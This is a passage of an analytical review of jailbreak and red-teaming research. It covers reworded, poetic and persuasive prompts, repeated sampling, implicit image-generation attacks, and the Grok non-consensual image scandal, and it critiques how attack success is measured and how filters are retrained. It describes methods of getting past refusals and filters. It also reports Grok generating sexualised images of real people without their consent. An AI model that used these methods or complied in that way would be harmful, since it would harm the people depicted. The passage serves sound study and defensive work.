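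One of the successes they print looks like an example of this. The original request asked how to break into a government database and steal data. The rewrite asked why spies do so, and GPT-4o listed motives such as national security and economic espionage. The researchers say the harmful intent survived, but nothing in the printed answer would help anyone break into a database. The program discards rewrites it calculates are too different from the original, but this check evidently doesn't always filter out rewrites that change "how" to "why".

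The results also varied by type of harm. Requests about self-harm avoided a refusal 96% of the time and hateful ones 95%, but those about cybercrime only 74%, although their toxicity scores fell the most. According to the researchers, a hateful request carries its harm in a few words, while technical terms still reveal the purpose of a hacking request after the toxic words are gone. But if the harm is in a few words, replacing them may remove it. The hateful group also had only 20 requests, and 19 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 76% to 99%.

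### What the 84% is based on

Wang and colleagues report a higher figure in their abstract, an average of 84.0% on the 457 prompts and four models. This figure comes from a second version of the program, which tries a wider range of replacement words. The only detailed results they print for that version cover 50 prompts on GPT-4o, so the 84% amounts to 42 of 50 replies.

Those 50 prompts were probably easier than average, because the main version got 78% on them but only 69.8% on GPT-4o with the full set. The second version may well be better, but it beat the main one by only three replies. For the full test, the figure to quote is 75.6%.

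### An answer is not always a harmful answer

Both figures count a reply as a success if it contains no stock refusal phrase, such as "I cannot". An invented example shows how much that can matter. Suppose researchers reword 100 forbidden requests and the chatbot answers 80 of them. When they read everything, they find that 50 of the rewrites still ask for the forbidden thing and that 30 of the replies provide it:

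| | Harmful answer | Harmless answer | Refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite keeps its meaning | 30 | 5 | 15 | 50 |
| Rewrite loses its meaning | 0 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 30 | 50 | 20 | 100 |

A study that counts every reply without a refusal phrase as a success would report a success rate of 80%. Someone using this method to get forbidden text would succeed 30% of the time. When a rewrite kept the original meaning, the chatbot gave a harmful answer 60% of the time (30 of 50), and this is the rate to compare with the rate for the original requests. The 80% figure therefore exaggerates the harm, but the claim that indirect wording gets past the filter could still be right, since 60% would be a serious failure if the chatbot had refused nearly all the original requests.

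Lost meaning could also help produce the link between toxicity scores and refusals. In the example, the chatbot answered 90% of the rewrites that lost their harmful meaning and 70% of those that kept it. If the harmless rewrites also had lower toxicity scores, low scores would go with fewer refusals partly because some requests were no longer harmful. *EvoHarmBench* and CITA checked whether rewrites had lost their meaning, but Wang and colleagues report no human check of this, so we can't fill in this table for their study.

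The scoring method alone can greatly change the measured success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight kinds of jailbreak on three small open models, using 50 AdvBench requests. They scored the replies in two ways, by looking for refusal phrases and by having a language model judge whether each reply gave a specific and convincing answer. Rewording succeeded on 100% of requests to Qwen3 by the first method and 4% by the second. For requests translated into less common languages, the average success rate fell from 96.0% to 2.7%. Many of the replies they inspected had only translated the request back into English.

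Nobody has validated that judge on these replies, so the 4% and 2.7% may be too low. Checking replies for refusal phrases can also make a chatbot seem safer than it is. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) read a sample of replies that a panel of judge models had unanimously labelled harmful. About a fifth opened with a refusal or an educational framing, but most of these then supplied the forbidden material.

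Scoring replies for toxicity doesn't solve the problem either. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that a reply can contain toxic language without answering the request, and that a harmful answer can use neutral language. A toxicity score is more relevant when the user wants an insult, though it may still miss a veiled one.

### Old successes and repeated tries

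*How Johnny can persuade LLMs to jailbreak them*, a 2024 paper by Yi Zeng and colleagues, used 40 strategies of human persuasion to reword harmful requests. According to Wang and colleagues, the reworded requests had success rates above 92% on Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported in the same year that putting a request in the past tense could also get round refusal training.

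Nguyen and colleagues retested persuasion on Llama 2 with five of the strategies, counting a request as successful if any of the five versions worked. Using their content judge, they measured a success rate of 22%, far below the original result. The rate was 36% on Qwen3 and 100% on Vicuna, an older open model. The retest used fewer strategies and a different model to write the prompts, so it shows that the 2024 figure depends heavily on how the test is set up, not that the figure was wrong.

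Repeated tries can raise a success rate without making any single attempt more effective. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. To test repetition alone, Nguyen and colleagues sent each of their 50 requests to Llama 2 a hundred times, unchanged. When they sent each request once, none had succeeded, whether judged by the absence of a refusal phrase or by the content judge. With a hundred tries, every request got at least one reply without a refusal phrase, and half got a harmful answer according to the content judge. One of the researchers read the replies and put that share at about 42%.

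Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They sent plain requests to Llama 2 50 times each, using a setting that makes replies more random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier evaluation, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on that model with about the same number of tries. The two studies used different judges, so the gap is uncertain, but a good part of the jailbreak's success may have come from repetition.

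The same thing could mislead users who test filters by trial and error. Someone who gets an answer after rewording a hint ten times will probably credit the last wording, even though an earlier one might have worked on a second try.

### Requests in verse

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues at the Italian research group Icaro Lab tested 25 models from nine companies with requests written as poems. They gave each prompt only one try. Three of the 25 models also judged whether the content of each reply was unsafe, with the majority deciding, and people checked a sample of the verdicts.

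The researchers wrote 20 of the poems by hand, and on average 62% got an unsafe reply. The rate ranged from 0% for GPT-5 nano to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These poems covered weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI systems escaping control, so the 62% doesn't measure how often requests for sexual or hateful text succeed.

A larger test used a language model to turn 1,200 harmful requests into verse. The requests came from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, and covered 12 kinds of harm. The rate of unsafe replies rose from 8.08% for prose to 43.07% for verse. This is better evidence for the claim about wording because it compares the same requests in two styles.

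The effect varied widely between developers, despite the paper's title. When requests were written in verse instead of prose, the rate of unsafe replies rose from 9.9% to 72.0% for DeepSeek's models, but only from 1.8% to 8.7% for OpenAI's and from 2.1% to 5.2% for Anthropic's. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave slightly fewer unsafe replies to verse than to prose.

Even in this test, a request could lose its original meaning when rewritten as a poem. The researchers discarded the poems that no longer fitted the original category of harm, which were under 1% of the total. But a poem could stay in its category and ask for something different. For example, a question about why spies steal data might still count as cybercrime. The researchers also counted willing engagement with a harmful request as unsafe, which is a lower bar than supplying usable instructions.

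The hand-written poems described their subject in metaphors but ended with an explicit instruction, and the poems written by the language model followed the same pattern. They are therefore a better test of whether an unusual style weakens refusals than of whether a chatbot will act on a request that is only implied.

Metaphor doesn't seem to be essential. The same group got high success rates with folktales in *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026). *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026) analysed features of the poems such as sound, vocabulary and structure, and found that no single poetic device was necessary or sufficient. Both findings fit the idea that refusals weaken whenever a request looks unlike the examples used in training, but they don't prove it.

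### Results on 2026 models

Icaro Lab repeated the exercise with 31 mostly newer models and five literary or scholarly disguises, none of them in verse. Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, report that the rate of unsafe replies rose from 3.84% for plain requests to about 55% for disguised ones. With disguised requests, the rate was 15.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, 30.2% for GPT-5.4 and 73.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

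Besides changing the style, each disguised prompt gives the model a task, such as interpreting a difficult text, which may distract it from the harm. The judging may also have raised the success rates, because the judges were told to call a reply unsafe whenever they were uncertain, and they saw the reply without the request. The same judges gave the plain requests a success rate of only 3.84%, but a flat refusal is much easier to judge with certainty than an essay interpreting an invented text.

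Other tests of the same models give very different numbers. In Cisco's *proprietary problems*, single-message attacks succeeded only 2.74% of the time on GPT-5.4, although soft paraphrase was among the more effective kinds. Google's open model Gemma 4 31B gave unsafe replies to 68.4% of Icaro Lab's disguised requests. But in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), Gemma gave fewer unsafe replies to jailbreaks than to plain requests.

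That benchmark tested eight open models with 264 requests and eleven known jailbreak techniques. Overall, the jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe replies from 11.08% to 18.65%, but three of the models gave unsafe replies less often under attack. These models may have detected the disguise and refused because of it, or failed to interpret the disguised request. The automatic evaluator may also have misclassified their replies.

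The evaluator's errors make the reported rate of 18.65% unreliable. When the researchers compared the evaluator with human labels, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Those error rates can't have held in the main test, because the evaluator would then have flagged about 38% of replies even if every one had been safe, which is twice the rate it reported. The labelled sample probably contained harder cases, and the true rate under attack could be higher or lower than 18.65%. Maple and colleagues warn against treating these rates as precise. They also failed to reproduce some published success rates, partly because earlier studies had defined success differently and tested older models.

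Franco ran the strictest test, with 7,826 harmful requests on three Claude models. An attacking model reworded each request once to make it more persuasive, and an attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models from different companies rated the reply harmful. The success rate was 3.00% for Opus 4.8, 0.42% for Fable 5 and 7.63% for the newer Fable 5.1. Fable 5 often gave no reply, but excluding the empty replies raised its rate only to 0.69%.

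Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which still did better than Fable 5 on child safety when the attacker could revise its prompts, so the results don't establish that Fable 5.1 was worse in general. The panel upheld between 15.5% and 93.8% of the successes that a first judge had flagged, depending on the model and the attack. A study with one lenient judge could therefore have reported much higher rates for some of these attacks and nearly the same rates for others.

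These rates are far below the 75.6% in the OTTER study. Newer models are probably harder to fool with mild wording, but we can't tell how much of the gap comes from better safeguards and how much from stricter scoring.

### Sexual and hateful requests

Most of these studies are mainly about dangerous instructions. The requests in the OTTER study included 20 hateful ones, but its list of harms has no category for adult sexual content. Three larger tests did report separate rates for both, including an earlier MLCommons test whose results Bisconti and colleagues reprint. The table shows the share of replies judged unsafe for plain requests and then for disguised ones:

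| Test | Sexual content | Hate |
|---|---|---|
| MLCommons, 2025 | 40.7% → 47.1% | 11.1% → 36.8% |
| Verse, 2025 | 11.9% → 36.5% | 5.4% → 39.7% |
| MLCommons, 2026 | 20.3% → 17.7% | 17.7% → 21.8% |

Success rates can't be compared directly across the three tests, because the models, disguises and judges differed. But in all three, disguising a request helped less with sexual content than with any other category of harm, and in the 2026 test it didn't help at all. Disguise helped much more with hateful content than with sexual content in the first two tests, and helped slightly in the third.

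Perhaps models already answer so many plain sexual requests that disguising them makes less difference. This can't be the whole explanation, because about 80% of the plain sexual requests in the 2026 test got a safe reply, which left plenty of room for unsafe replies to increase. Disguised requests may also get tamer answers. A poem about desire may draw another poem about desire, which a judge would probably rate as safe.

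Some sexual test requests may also be harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly forbidden prompts from an earlier study, in which models had answered up to 94% of the plain requests in some categories. The adult-content prompts included questions about using dating apps and how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Answering these doesn't break the companies' rules under any reasonable reading, so a high success rate on them doesn't indicate a weak safeguard.

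Franco's results suggest that recent models are still vulnerable to persuasive rewording of hateful requests. It succeeded on 11.3% of requests to Fable 5.1 in the category covering bias, harassment and hate speech, compared with 0.6% for Fable 5. In the category combining sexual material with gore and cultural offence, the rates were 8.2% for Fable 5.1 and 0.4% for Fable 5.

The finding that wording affects refusal probably carries over from dangerous instructions to sexual and hateful text, but the success rates don't. Instructions for a cyberattack are harmful only if they help someone carry it out, so a vague or mistaken answer may do little damage. Maple and colleagues note that with hateful or sexual text, the content itself is the harm. An insult can hurt without being accurate, so a judge that looks for specific, convincing details could wrongly rate it as safe.

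Success is also harder to define when a request is only hinted at. If a user hints at an erotic scene and the chatbot writes a tender one that stops before any sex, a judge can't easily tell whether the hint failed or the user wanted nothing more explicit.

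## What happens when hints are used to get images?

A chatbot can answer a hint in words that are just as vague, but a picture of a person has to show them either dressed or undressed. So if a user hints at a nude and an image generator produces one, an inoffensive sentence has led to an openly sexual picture. A filter that checks only the sentence has nothing to detect, although one that checks the picture may detect the nudity easily.

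Image generators can also produce sexual pictures when the request doesn't hint at them. They learn from huge collections of captioned pictures. A short request leaves most details open, including the pose, clothes and background, so the generator fills them in with whatever usually goes with those words in the pictures it learned from. If many pictures with similar captions are nudes, a request for an ordinary portrait may produce a nude too.

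### A contest for harmless-looking requests

Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (*Adversarial Nibbler*, 2024) call a request "implicitly adversarial" if it looks safe but leads an image generator to make an unsafe picture for a reason that isn't obvious. They collected such requests through a public contest, whose first round ran from July to October 2023. Contestants typed a request, saw up to 12 pictures from five generators (DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion), and submitted any picture they thought harmful. Five professional raters then judged the request and the picture. Each rater who called the request safe and the picture unsafe earned the contestant 0.2 points, so an openly unsafe request earned little or nothing.

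In that round, 88 contestants submitted 1,518 pairs of requests and pictures. They labelled about 55% of the pictures sexually explicit, 27% stereotyped, 21% violent and 2% hateful, with some pictures in more than one class. The raters largely agreed with them about sexual content. A majority of raters found it in 769 pictures, compared with the contestants' 821. But a majority found stereotypes in only 3 pictures, compared with the contestants' 407. *From Seed to Harvest* (Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) counts 6,105 requests over all four rounds, 3,748 of them unique, and reports that sexual requests outnumbered hateful ones eight to one.

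Contestants could look for whatever was easiest to get, and one of them supplied more than a third of the first round's entries, so the contest doesn't show that most people who hint to image generators want nudes.

The contestants also reported their methods. About 14% of entries relied on visual similarity, naming something harmless that looks like something forbidden, as red paint can look like blood. About 10% used coded language, and 11% combined harmless things that become offensive together. The researchers used the contestants' explanations to add wordplay, such as double meanings and vague phrases, and requests that exploit gaps in a generator's knowledge of a religion or culture.

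But contestants said they had used no particular strategy for half the entries, so "implicitly adversarial" covers much more than hinting. The words most strongly associated with sexual pictures were mainly illustrators' names and general terms for digital art, none of which has a sexual meaning. The enthusiast's favourite wording may account for part of that association, but the generators had presumably also learned that pictures in those styles often contain nudity. A user who only liked the style could therefore have got a sexual picture by accident.

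The raters often disagreed with the contestants about strategy. A majority of raters saw coded language in 336 entries, more than twice as many as the contestants reported. They confirmed only one of the 164 supposedly offensive combinations. So the contest shows the variety of strategies better than it shows how common each one is.

### Checking the words or the picture

Quaye and colleagues also ran five text classifiers on the requests and seven image classifiers on the pictures. They counted an item as flagged if any one of the classifiers objected. Their results can be used to work out what each kind of check would have done with the first round's entries:

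| Check | Unsafe pictures let through | Safe pictures stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers | 80% | 32% |
| A text check that always agreed with the raters | 44% | 29% |
| Image classifiers | 14% | 13% |

"Unsafe" here means that fewer than three of the five raters called the item safe.

The text classifiers missed many requests that human raters found suspicious. The raters declined to call nearly half of the requests safe, and the classifiers passed 69% of those. Misses were especially common when requests relied on coded language or visual similarity. A better text classifier could catch some of these requests.

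The middle row shows the limits of improving text classifiers. Even a classifier that matched the raters on every request would have let through 44% of the unsafe pictures, because most raters saw nothing wrong with the words that produced them. A check on the text alone could stop those pictures only by blocking requests that people consider harmless.

These percentages overstate how weak text checks are in everyday use. Contestants submitted an entry only after they had found a picture they thought was harmful, and the scoring rewarded innocent wording. Ordinary users send many blunt requests, which a text check can stop before the generator produces anything.

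Image checks can also miss some kinds of harm. Stable Diffusion's filter converts each picture into numbers and measures how close they are to the numbers for 17 fixed sexual concepts. An earlier study that Quaye and colleagues cite found that this filter could stop sexual pictures but let through violence and gore. The contest's seven classifiers together covered more kinds of harm but still missed one unsafe picture in seven.

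### Requests written by language models

For the 2025 follow-up, Quaye and colleagues had four language models multiply the contestants' work. They picked 1,000 requests, 250 for each kind of harm, and had the models write variations using seven strategies. About 12 hours of computing produced 27,650 new requests, whereas collecting the originals had taken months. Five generators then made over 138,000 pictures from them, and three automatic detectors checked the results:

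| Detector | Flagged: contestants' pictures | Flagged: new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet, for nudity | 41.1% | 30.8% |
| Stable Diffusion's filter, for sexual content | 15.4% | 36.3% |
| Q16, for inappropriate content in general | 18.4% | 11.7% |

Two of the success rates fell and the third more than doubled, though the researchers call them comparable. The comparison is also unfair to the new requests, because the contestants had chosen their pictures for looking harmful, while the right-hand column covers every picture the generators made.

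It is also unclear what the detectors were measuring. Stable Diffusion's filter flagged 40.7% of the pictures from requests about stereotypes and 39.6% of those from sexual requests. The variations may have drifted from their original subjects, or the filter may have raised many false alarms. In either case, we can't tell from these rates how often a sexual hint produced a sexual picture.

Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*, automated the whole search. One model wrote requests, another judged the resulting pictures, and the first used the verdicts to revise its wording over 20 rounds. An attempt succeeded if the request passed a text check and the picture was harmful. On four open generators, the success rate depended mostly on who decided what was harmful:

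| Judge | Success rate across the four generators |
|---|---|
| Gemma, a general-purpose model | 30–59% |
| LLaVA Guard, a safety model | 24–50% |
| At least one of three people | 34–37% |
| A majority of three people | 11–15% |
| All three people | 1.5–3% |
| Google's SafeSearch | 0.1–1.7% |

On the commercial service the study tested, Stable Diffusion's, the rate was 50% when measured with Gemma, 38% with LLaVA Guard and 1% with SafeSearch. Ma and colleagues give no human ratings for that service.

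Gemma's figures are probably too high because it had already judged the pictures during the search, so the requests were adapted to whatever it classified as harmful. The automatic judges also scored three pictures per request and counted a success if at least one was harmful, while the people judged one picture at a time. If each picture had an independent 12% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one in three would be about 32%. Pictures from the same request tend to resemble each other, so the real effect of three tries is probably smaller.

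The people also applied a stricter test to the wording, because they had to agree that the request itself looked harmless. Some requests evidently didn't look harmless. One of the study's printed examples of implicit wording openly asks for a gory hospital scene.

Ma and colleagues attribute SafeSearch's low figures to its narrow focus on adult and violent content and its caution about flagging. The narrow focus can't be the whole explanation, because in a separate test using only the sexual category, the success rate was still 3.5% by SafeSearch's measure, compared with about 37% for the other two judges. The majority vote, at 11% to 15%, seems the most sensible estimate for these generators. That is well below the headline figures, but it would still be a serious failure rate for requests that look innocent.

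### Grok and the blunt request

In the best-known case of image abuse by chatbot users, many people asked directly instead of hinting. In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress people in real photos, and Grok posted the altered pictures in public.

*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok posted between 31 December and 8 January were sexualised images of women. The New York Times ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated a total of just over three million sexualised images from a random sample of 20,000. Its estimate is higher partly because it covered two more days and included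 men and children. It also counted images of people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, so not all of the three million were nudes.

The number of images Grok posted rose fourteenfold, from 311,762 in the nine days before, after Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, posted a Grok-generated image of himself in a bikini. It seems much more likely that users discovered an easy tool than that they all became skilled at wording requests.

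In *Grok'd*, the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a research organisation, examined about 1,600 requests from a single hour on 7 January. Of the 1,168 requests to alter images of women, 98% were sexual. More than half of all the requests contained similar or repeated language, and many were nearly identical. CIR concluded that X could easily detect and block these phrases without affecting other uses much.

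However, CIR found the requests by searching for keywords, and requests that share keywords tend to look alike. The search probably missed anyone who hinted in unusual language. The finding therefore shows that a lot of the abuse was blunt, but not that hints were rare. Blunt requests also still worked during the week it covers, so users had no reason to try anything else.

On 8 January X limited Grok's image generation on the platform to paying users, but the separate Grok app still worked without a subscription (Bloomberg, *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content*, 2026). On 14 January X announced measures to stop Grok from undressing real people in images (Kapoor, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, 2026).

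After that, according to Conger and colleagues, Grok's public account largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still produced pictures of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Users who asked for a leotard weren't necessarily hinting at anything, since they openly described the picture they wanted. But this is what one would expect if X had blocked particular words instead of the kind of picture.

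The private chatbot remained much less restrictive. For Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters uploaded clothed photos of themselves and one another in January and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of their 55 requests in the first batch and 29 of 43 in the second. With so few requests, the drop from 82% to 67% could be due to chance.

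The reporters made these requests openly rather than through hints, and often said that the person in the photo hadn't consented. In 31 of the first 45 requests that succeeded, they had told Grok that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the picture was meant to degrade the person. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama all declined the same or nearly the same requests. A filter that caught only explicit wording could have stopped much of what Grok let through.

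Some evidence suggests that hints became more common later. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reported that the new measures stopped obvious requests but that creative wording still worked. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that by June, WIRED had examined hundreds of public Grok links and found dozens of sexualised images and videos of famous women, as well as explicit videos of women who appeared to be invented. Users often got past the filters by using indirect descriptions instead of explicit terms.

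This fits the trial-and-error account, in which users reword a request after a block. But nobody has reported what share of requests used indirect wording in January, or followed the same users as the rules changed, so there is no before-and-after comparison. The public links are also a poor sample, because Grok keeps most creations private by default. Researchers told WIRED that the filters seemed to have reduced undressing images of real people, and users complained on Reddit about the stricter moderation. The measures may therefore have stopped many casual users and led persistent ones to hint.

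### Real people and invented ones

The contest and the Grok scandal involve different kinds of harm. A contestant who got a nude of an invented adult had found a fault in a generator, but had not exposed a real person. Some services allow such pictures, and Musk has said that Grok is supposed to permit some nudity of imaginary adults. An unwanted picture of this kind can still upset whoever sees it, particularly if it is violent.

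A sexualised picture of a real person harms someone who may have had no part in the conversation, even if the picture isn't explicit. Reuters neither requested nor received full nudity, but Grok put a reporter's colleague in a bikini after being told that the colleague was shy and that the sender wanted to pass the picture around the office. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) found that X and xAI broke federal privacy law by launching the image tool without proper safeguards, which let users create and share sexualised images of people without their consent.

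Consent is also a problem for image checks, which did well on the contest entries. A classifier might correctly describe a picture as a man in swimwear and pass it, since such pictures are usually harmless. The picture doesn't show whether the man is real or whether he agreed to it. In the Reuters test, that information was in the uploaded photo and the reporters' messages. If a user doesn't mention the lack of consent, as most people presumably wouldn't, the message doesn't reveal it either. The system would then have to treat any request to undress a person in an uploaded photo as suspect, however politely the user words it.

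### Violent pictures from a request with no subject

More recently, the British security firm Mindgard got gory and sexualised images from ChatGPT's GPT-5.4 model with a prompt that named no subject, according to the Nigerian news site Nairametrics, summarising a BBC report. Mindgard had slightly altered a popular prompt that people had been using to get funny pictures. Its founder, Peter Garraghan, called the altered version "a perfectly innocent-looking instruction".

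Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026) reports that the prompt's wording implied to ChatGPT that graphic content belonged in the picture. If so, the prompt hinted at the kind of picture and ChatGPT supplied the details, which is different from a user innocently asking for a joke and getting gore. Either way, a text filter looking for violent or sexual subjects would have found none in the prompt.

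Mindgard told OpenAI about the problem in May 2026 and received an automated reply. The firm says OpenAI's first fix was easy to get around. After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company said it had added safeguards against this type of prompt and that it combines automated systems with human review to block harmful material. The researchers found that further small changes to the wording still worked. A fix aimed at a particular wording has the same weakness as a word list, because rewording the prompt can get past it. The reports don't explain why OpenAI's checks on the finished pictures, if they ran, didn't block them.

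In July, Mindgard said that the prompt also worked on Grok and gave Axios a video of it working (*Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*, 2026). When Axios tried the prompt, Grok repeatedly refused. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed, as they can with text. None of these reports gives the number of attempts behind the pictures, so they don't show how often the prompt works.

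Garraghan also told Axios that someone could adapt the technique to make fake images of a real person. Axios doesn't report a test of this on Grok, but the concern is reasonable because Mindgard had already found a way to make ChatGPT produce nude fakes of real people, and then another after OpenAI fixed the first.

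## Which defences help, and what do they block by mistake?

Fixing a filter to block one wording, as OpenAI did with Mindgard's prompt, does not stop other wordings from getting through. A more general fix is to collect many messages that got past the filter, label them as harmful and retrain the filter on them, in the hope that it learns what they have in common.

### Training on the messages that got through

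Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, repeated this repair in a cycle. They began with a classifier trained on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowd workers then tried to write messages that they considered offensive but the classifier would pass. A message counted as offensive if it would be unacceptable in a friendly conversation with someone the writer had just met online. Workers could score up to five points, with two tries at each, and learned after each try whether the classifier had caught the message.

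Once they had 1,000 messages that worked, the researchers retrained the classifier on them and started again. From then on, a message counted only if it fooled both the original classifier and the latest version. Three rounds produced 3,000 messages. For comparison, the researchers collected another 3,000 offensive messages from workers who had no classifier to beat, and labelled 100 messages of each kind by hand:

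| Message contains or requires | No classifier to beat | Classifier to beat (first round) |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 13% | 0% |
| Other offensive words | 12% | 5% |
| Negation | 12% | 23% |
| Figurative language | 11% | 19% |
| Knowledge of the world | 8% | 14% |
| Sarcasm | 3% | 6% |

With only 100 messages in each column, the rise in sarcasm could easily be chance, and even the rise in figurative language isn't conclusive. The fall in profanity is much clearer. In a word-list count of all 6,000 messages, profanity appeared in 18.2% of those written freely and in 1.2% to 2.6% of those written to fool a classifier, depending on the round.

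These workers had no reason to want deniability, since nobody would punish them for an offensive message. They moved away from crude words because those words failed, as the trial-and-error account of hinting predicts.

On test messages from all three rounds, the original classifier had an F1 score of 0 and the final version scored 67.6. The original scored 0 because the collection included only messages it had passed. A fairer comparison is with a classifier retrained on the 3,000 freely written messages, which scored 41.8. Training on the same number of hard examples therefore gave a score about 26 points higher.

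The workers' own success rate is perhaps better evidence, because they could adapt to each new version. The share of their messages that got through fell from 74.3% in the first round to 31.1% in the second and 18.3% in the third. Retraining evidently made the classifier harder to fool, but someone with an 18.3% chance per message would still have about an 87% chance of getting at least one of ten independent messages through.

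The retraining also made the classifier flag more harmless comments. For every 100 offensive Wikipedia comments in the test data, the original classifier caught about 82 and flagged 14 harmless ones. The final version caught 86 and flagged 35 harmless ones. A version retrained on the freely written messages caught 82 and flagged 18 harmless ones, so most of the increase seems to come from the hard examples. These consist largely of ordinary words, so a classifier trained to flag them may also flag harmless comments that use ordinary words.

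### When the other side adapts too

Later experiments found different benefits from retraining, partly because they tested it in different ways. Wen and colleagues added 4,000 of their chatbot-written toxic replies to the training data for the BAD classifier. The retrained version caught 82.3% of GPT-3.5's toxic answers, up from 35.9%. For the LLaMA model they had trained to evade detection, the figure rose from 9.8% to 78.7%.

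The 9.8% is low partly because the LLaMA model was trained against that classifier. A version retrained only on GPT-3.5's answers still caught 71.6% of LLaMA's. This is encouraging, but LLaMA had first learned to write veiled insults by imitating GPT-3.5, so the two probably had a similar style. The test also included only toxic text, so a classifier that flagged more text of every kind would score higher too.

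Kang and colleagues used the hostile replies from CITA to train a defence model and tested it on five public collections of Chinese posts. It classified 91.97% of posts correctly, compared with 90.83% for the same model trained on a mixture of the public collections. All of the gain came from one collection, where accuracy rose from 84.9% to 93.7%, while average accuracy on the other four was slightly lower. The test used existing posts, so it doesn't show how well the model would handle new CITA attacks.

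*EvoHarmBench* did let the attacker respond. Jian and colleagues retrained three small models on moderation data from real platforms, then ran the full twelve rounds of rewriting against each of them. The table shows the share of posts that got through with their harmful meaning intact, before and after retraining:

| Moderator | All posts | Pornographic posts | Abusive posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 92.2% → 89.1% | 98.6% → 79.0% | 98.3% → 94.4% |
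| Qwen3-8B | 91.2% → 91.4% | 98.6% → 89.9% | 93.2% → 92.5% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 90.6% → 92.5% | 97.7% → 96.4% | 96.8% → 97.0% |

Retraining helped one model a little overall and the other two not at all, though both Qwen models got noticeably better at catching pornographic posts. The overall gains were probably limited because training on a fixed set of examples corrects only the weaknesses those examples reveal. An attacker who gets feedback can look for the remaining weaknesses, and a language model can do this quickly.

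This doesn't prove that the 2019 method would fail today. The three models learned from ordinary moderation data, and nobody retrained them between rounds on the rewrites that had got past them. Their attacker also had twelve rounds of detailed feedback, whereas Dinan's workers had two tries per point. A useful experiment would combine the two designs by retraining the moderator after each round of automated rewriting, and would also count wrongful blocks.

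Even without an adaptive attacker, a model that scores well on familiar tests may do worse on new prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten publicly available safety models. The most accurate, Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. Young suspects that the public prompts were in its training data. The new prompts may also have been harder, since many disguised a harmful request as business or research, so the 57-point gap probably has more than one cause. Another model, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, fell by only 6.5 points, but it sometimes answered a harmful request instead of classifying it.

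### Reading the whole conversation

More training can't help a filter that never receives the information it needs. For example, "You must have worked so hard on this" is sarcastic when it refers to a report full of blanks, but it will look like praise to a filter that receives only the sentence.

In a fourth round of tests, Dinan and colleagues showed workers part of a friendly conversation between strangers and asked for an offensive next line. For example, one worker told somebody who loved reading that menus don't count. The workers got 76.8% of their messages past the best of the retrained classifiers. Their messages were shorter than in earlier rounds because the conversation supplied part of the meaning.

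The researchers then trained new classifiers on these messages. One had an F1 score of 59.0 when given only the last line and 66.4 when also given the earlier lines, marked off from the last one. Adding the earlier lines hurt a simpler classifier that averaged the words together. Its score fell from 37.1 to 23.6, presumably because the harmless lines diluted the offensive one.

A filter that mostly judges messages one at a time can miss sexual meaning that builds up over several, as happened on Roblox. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* used screen recordings from 2024 and 2025 to collect about two million messages from 105,214 players. Roblox masks forbidden text before it appears, so any readable text had got past the filter. Players often began with role-play that looked innocent and became more suggestive over several messages, or spread a phrase over several lines so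 that no line contained all of it. Many Roblox players are minors, and the filter missed some harm to them.

To find these cases, the researchers divided the chat into blocks of 50 lines and had a language model judge each block. On 2,000 blocks that people had labelled, the model found 71% of the unsafe ones, but only 31% of its flags were correct. The researchers then reviewed some of the flags the model was most confident about in the full collection. Of 80 blocks flagged for sexual content, 41 were false alarms. A longer passage gives a moderator more evidence of innuendo, but it also contains more harmless remarks to mistake for innuendo.

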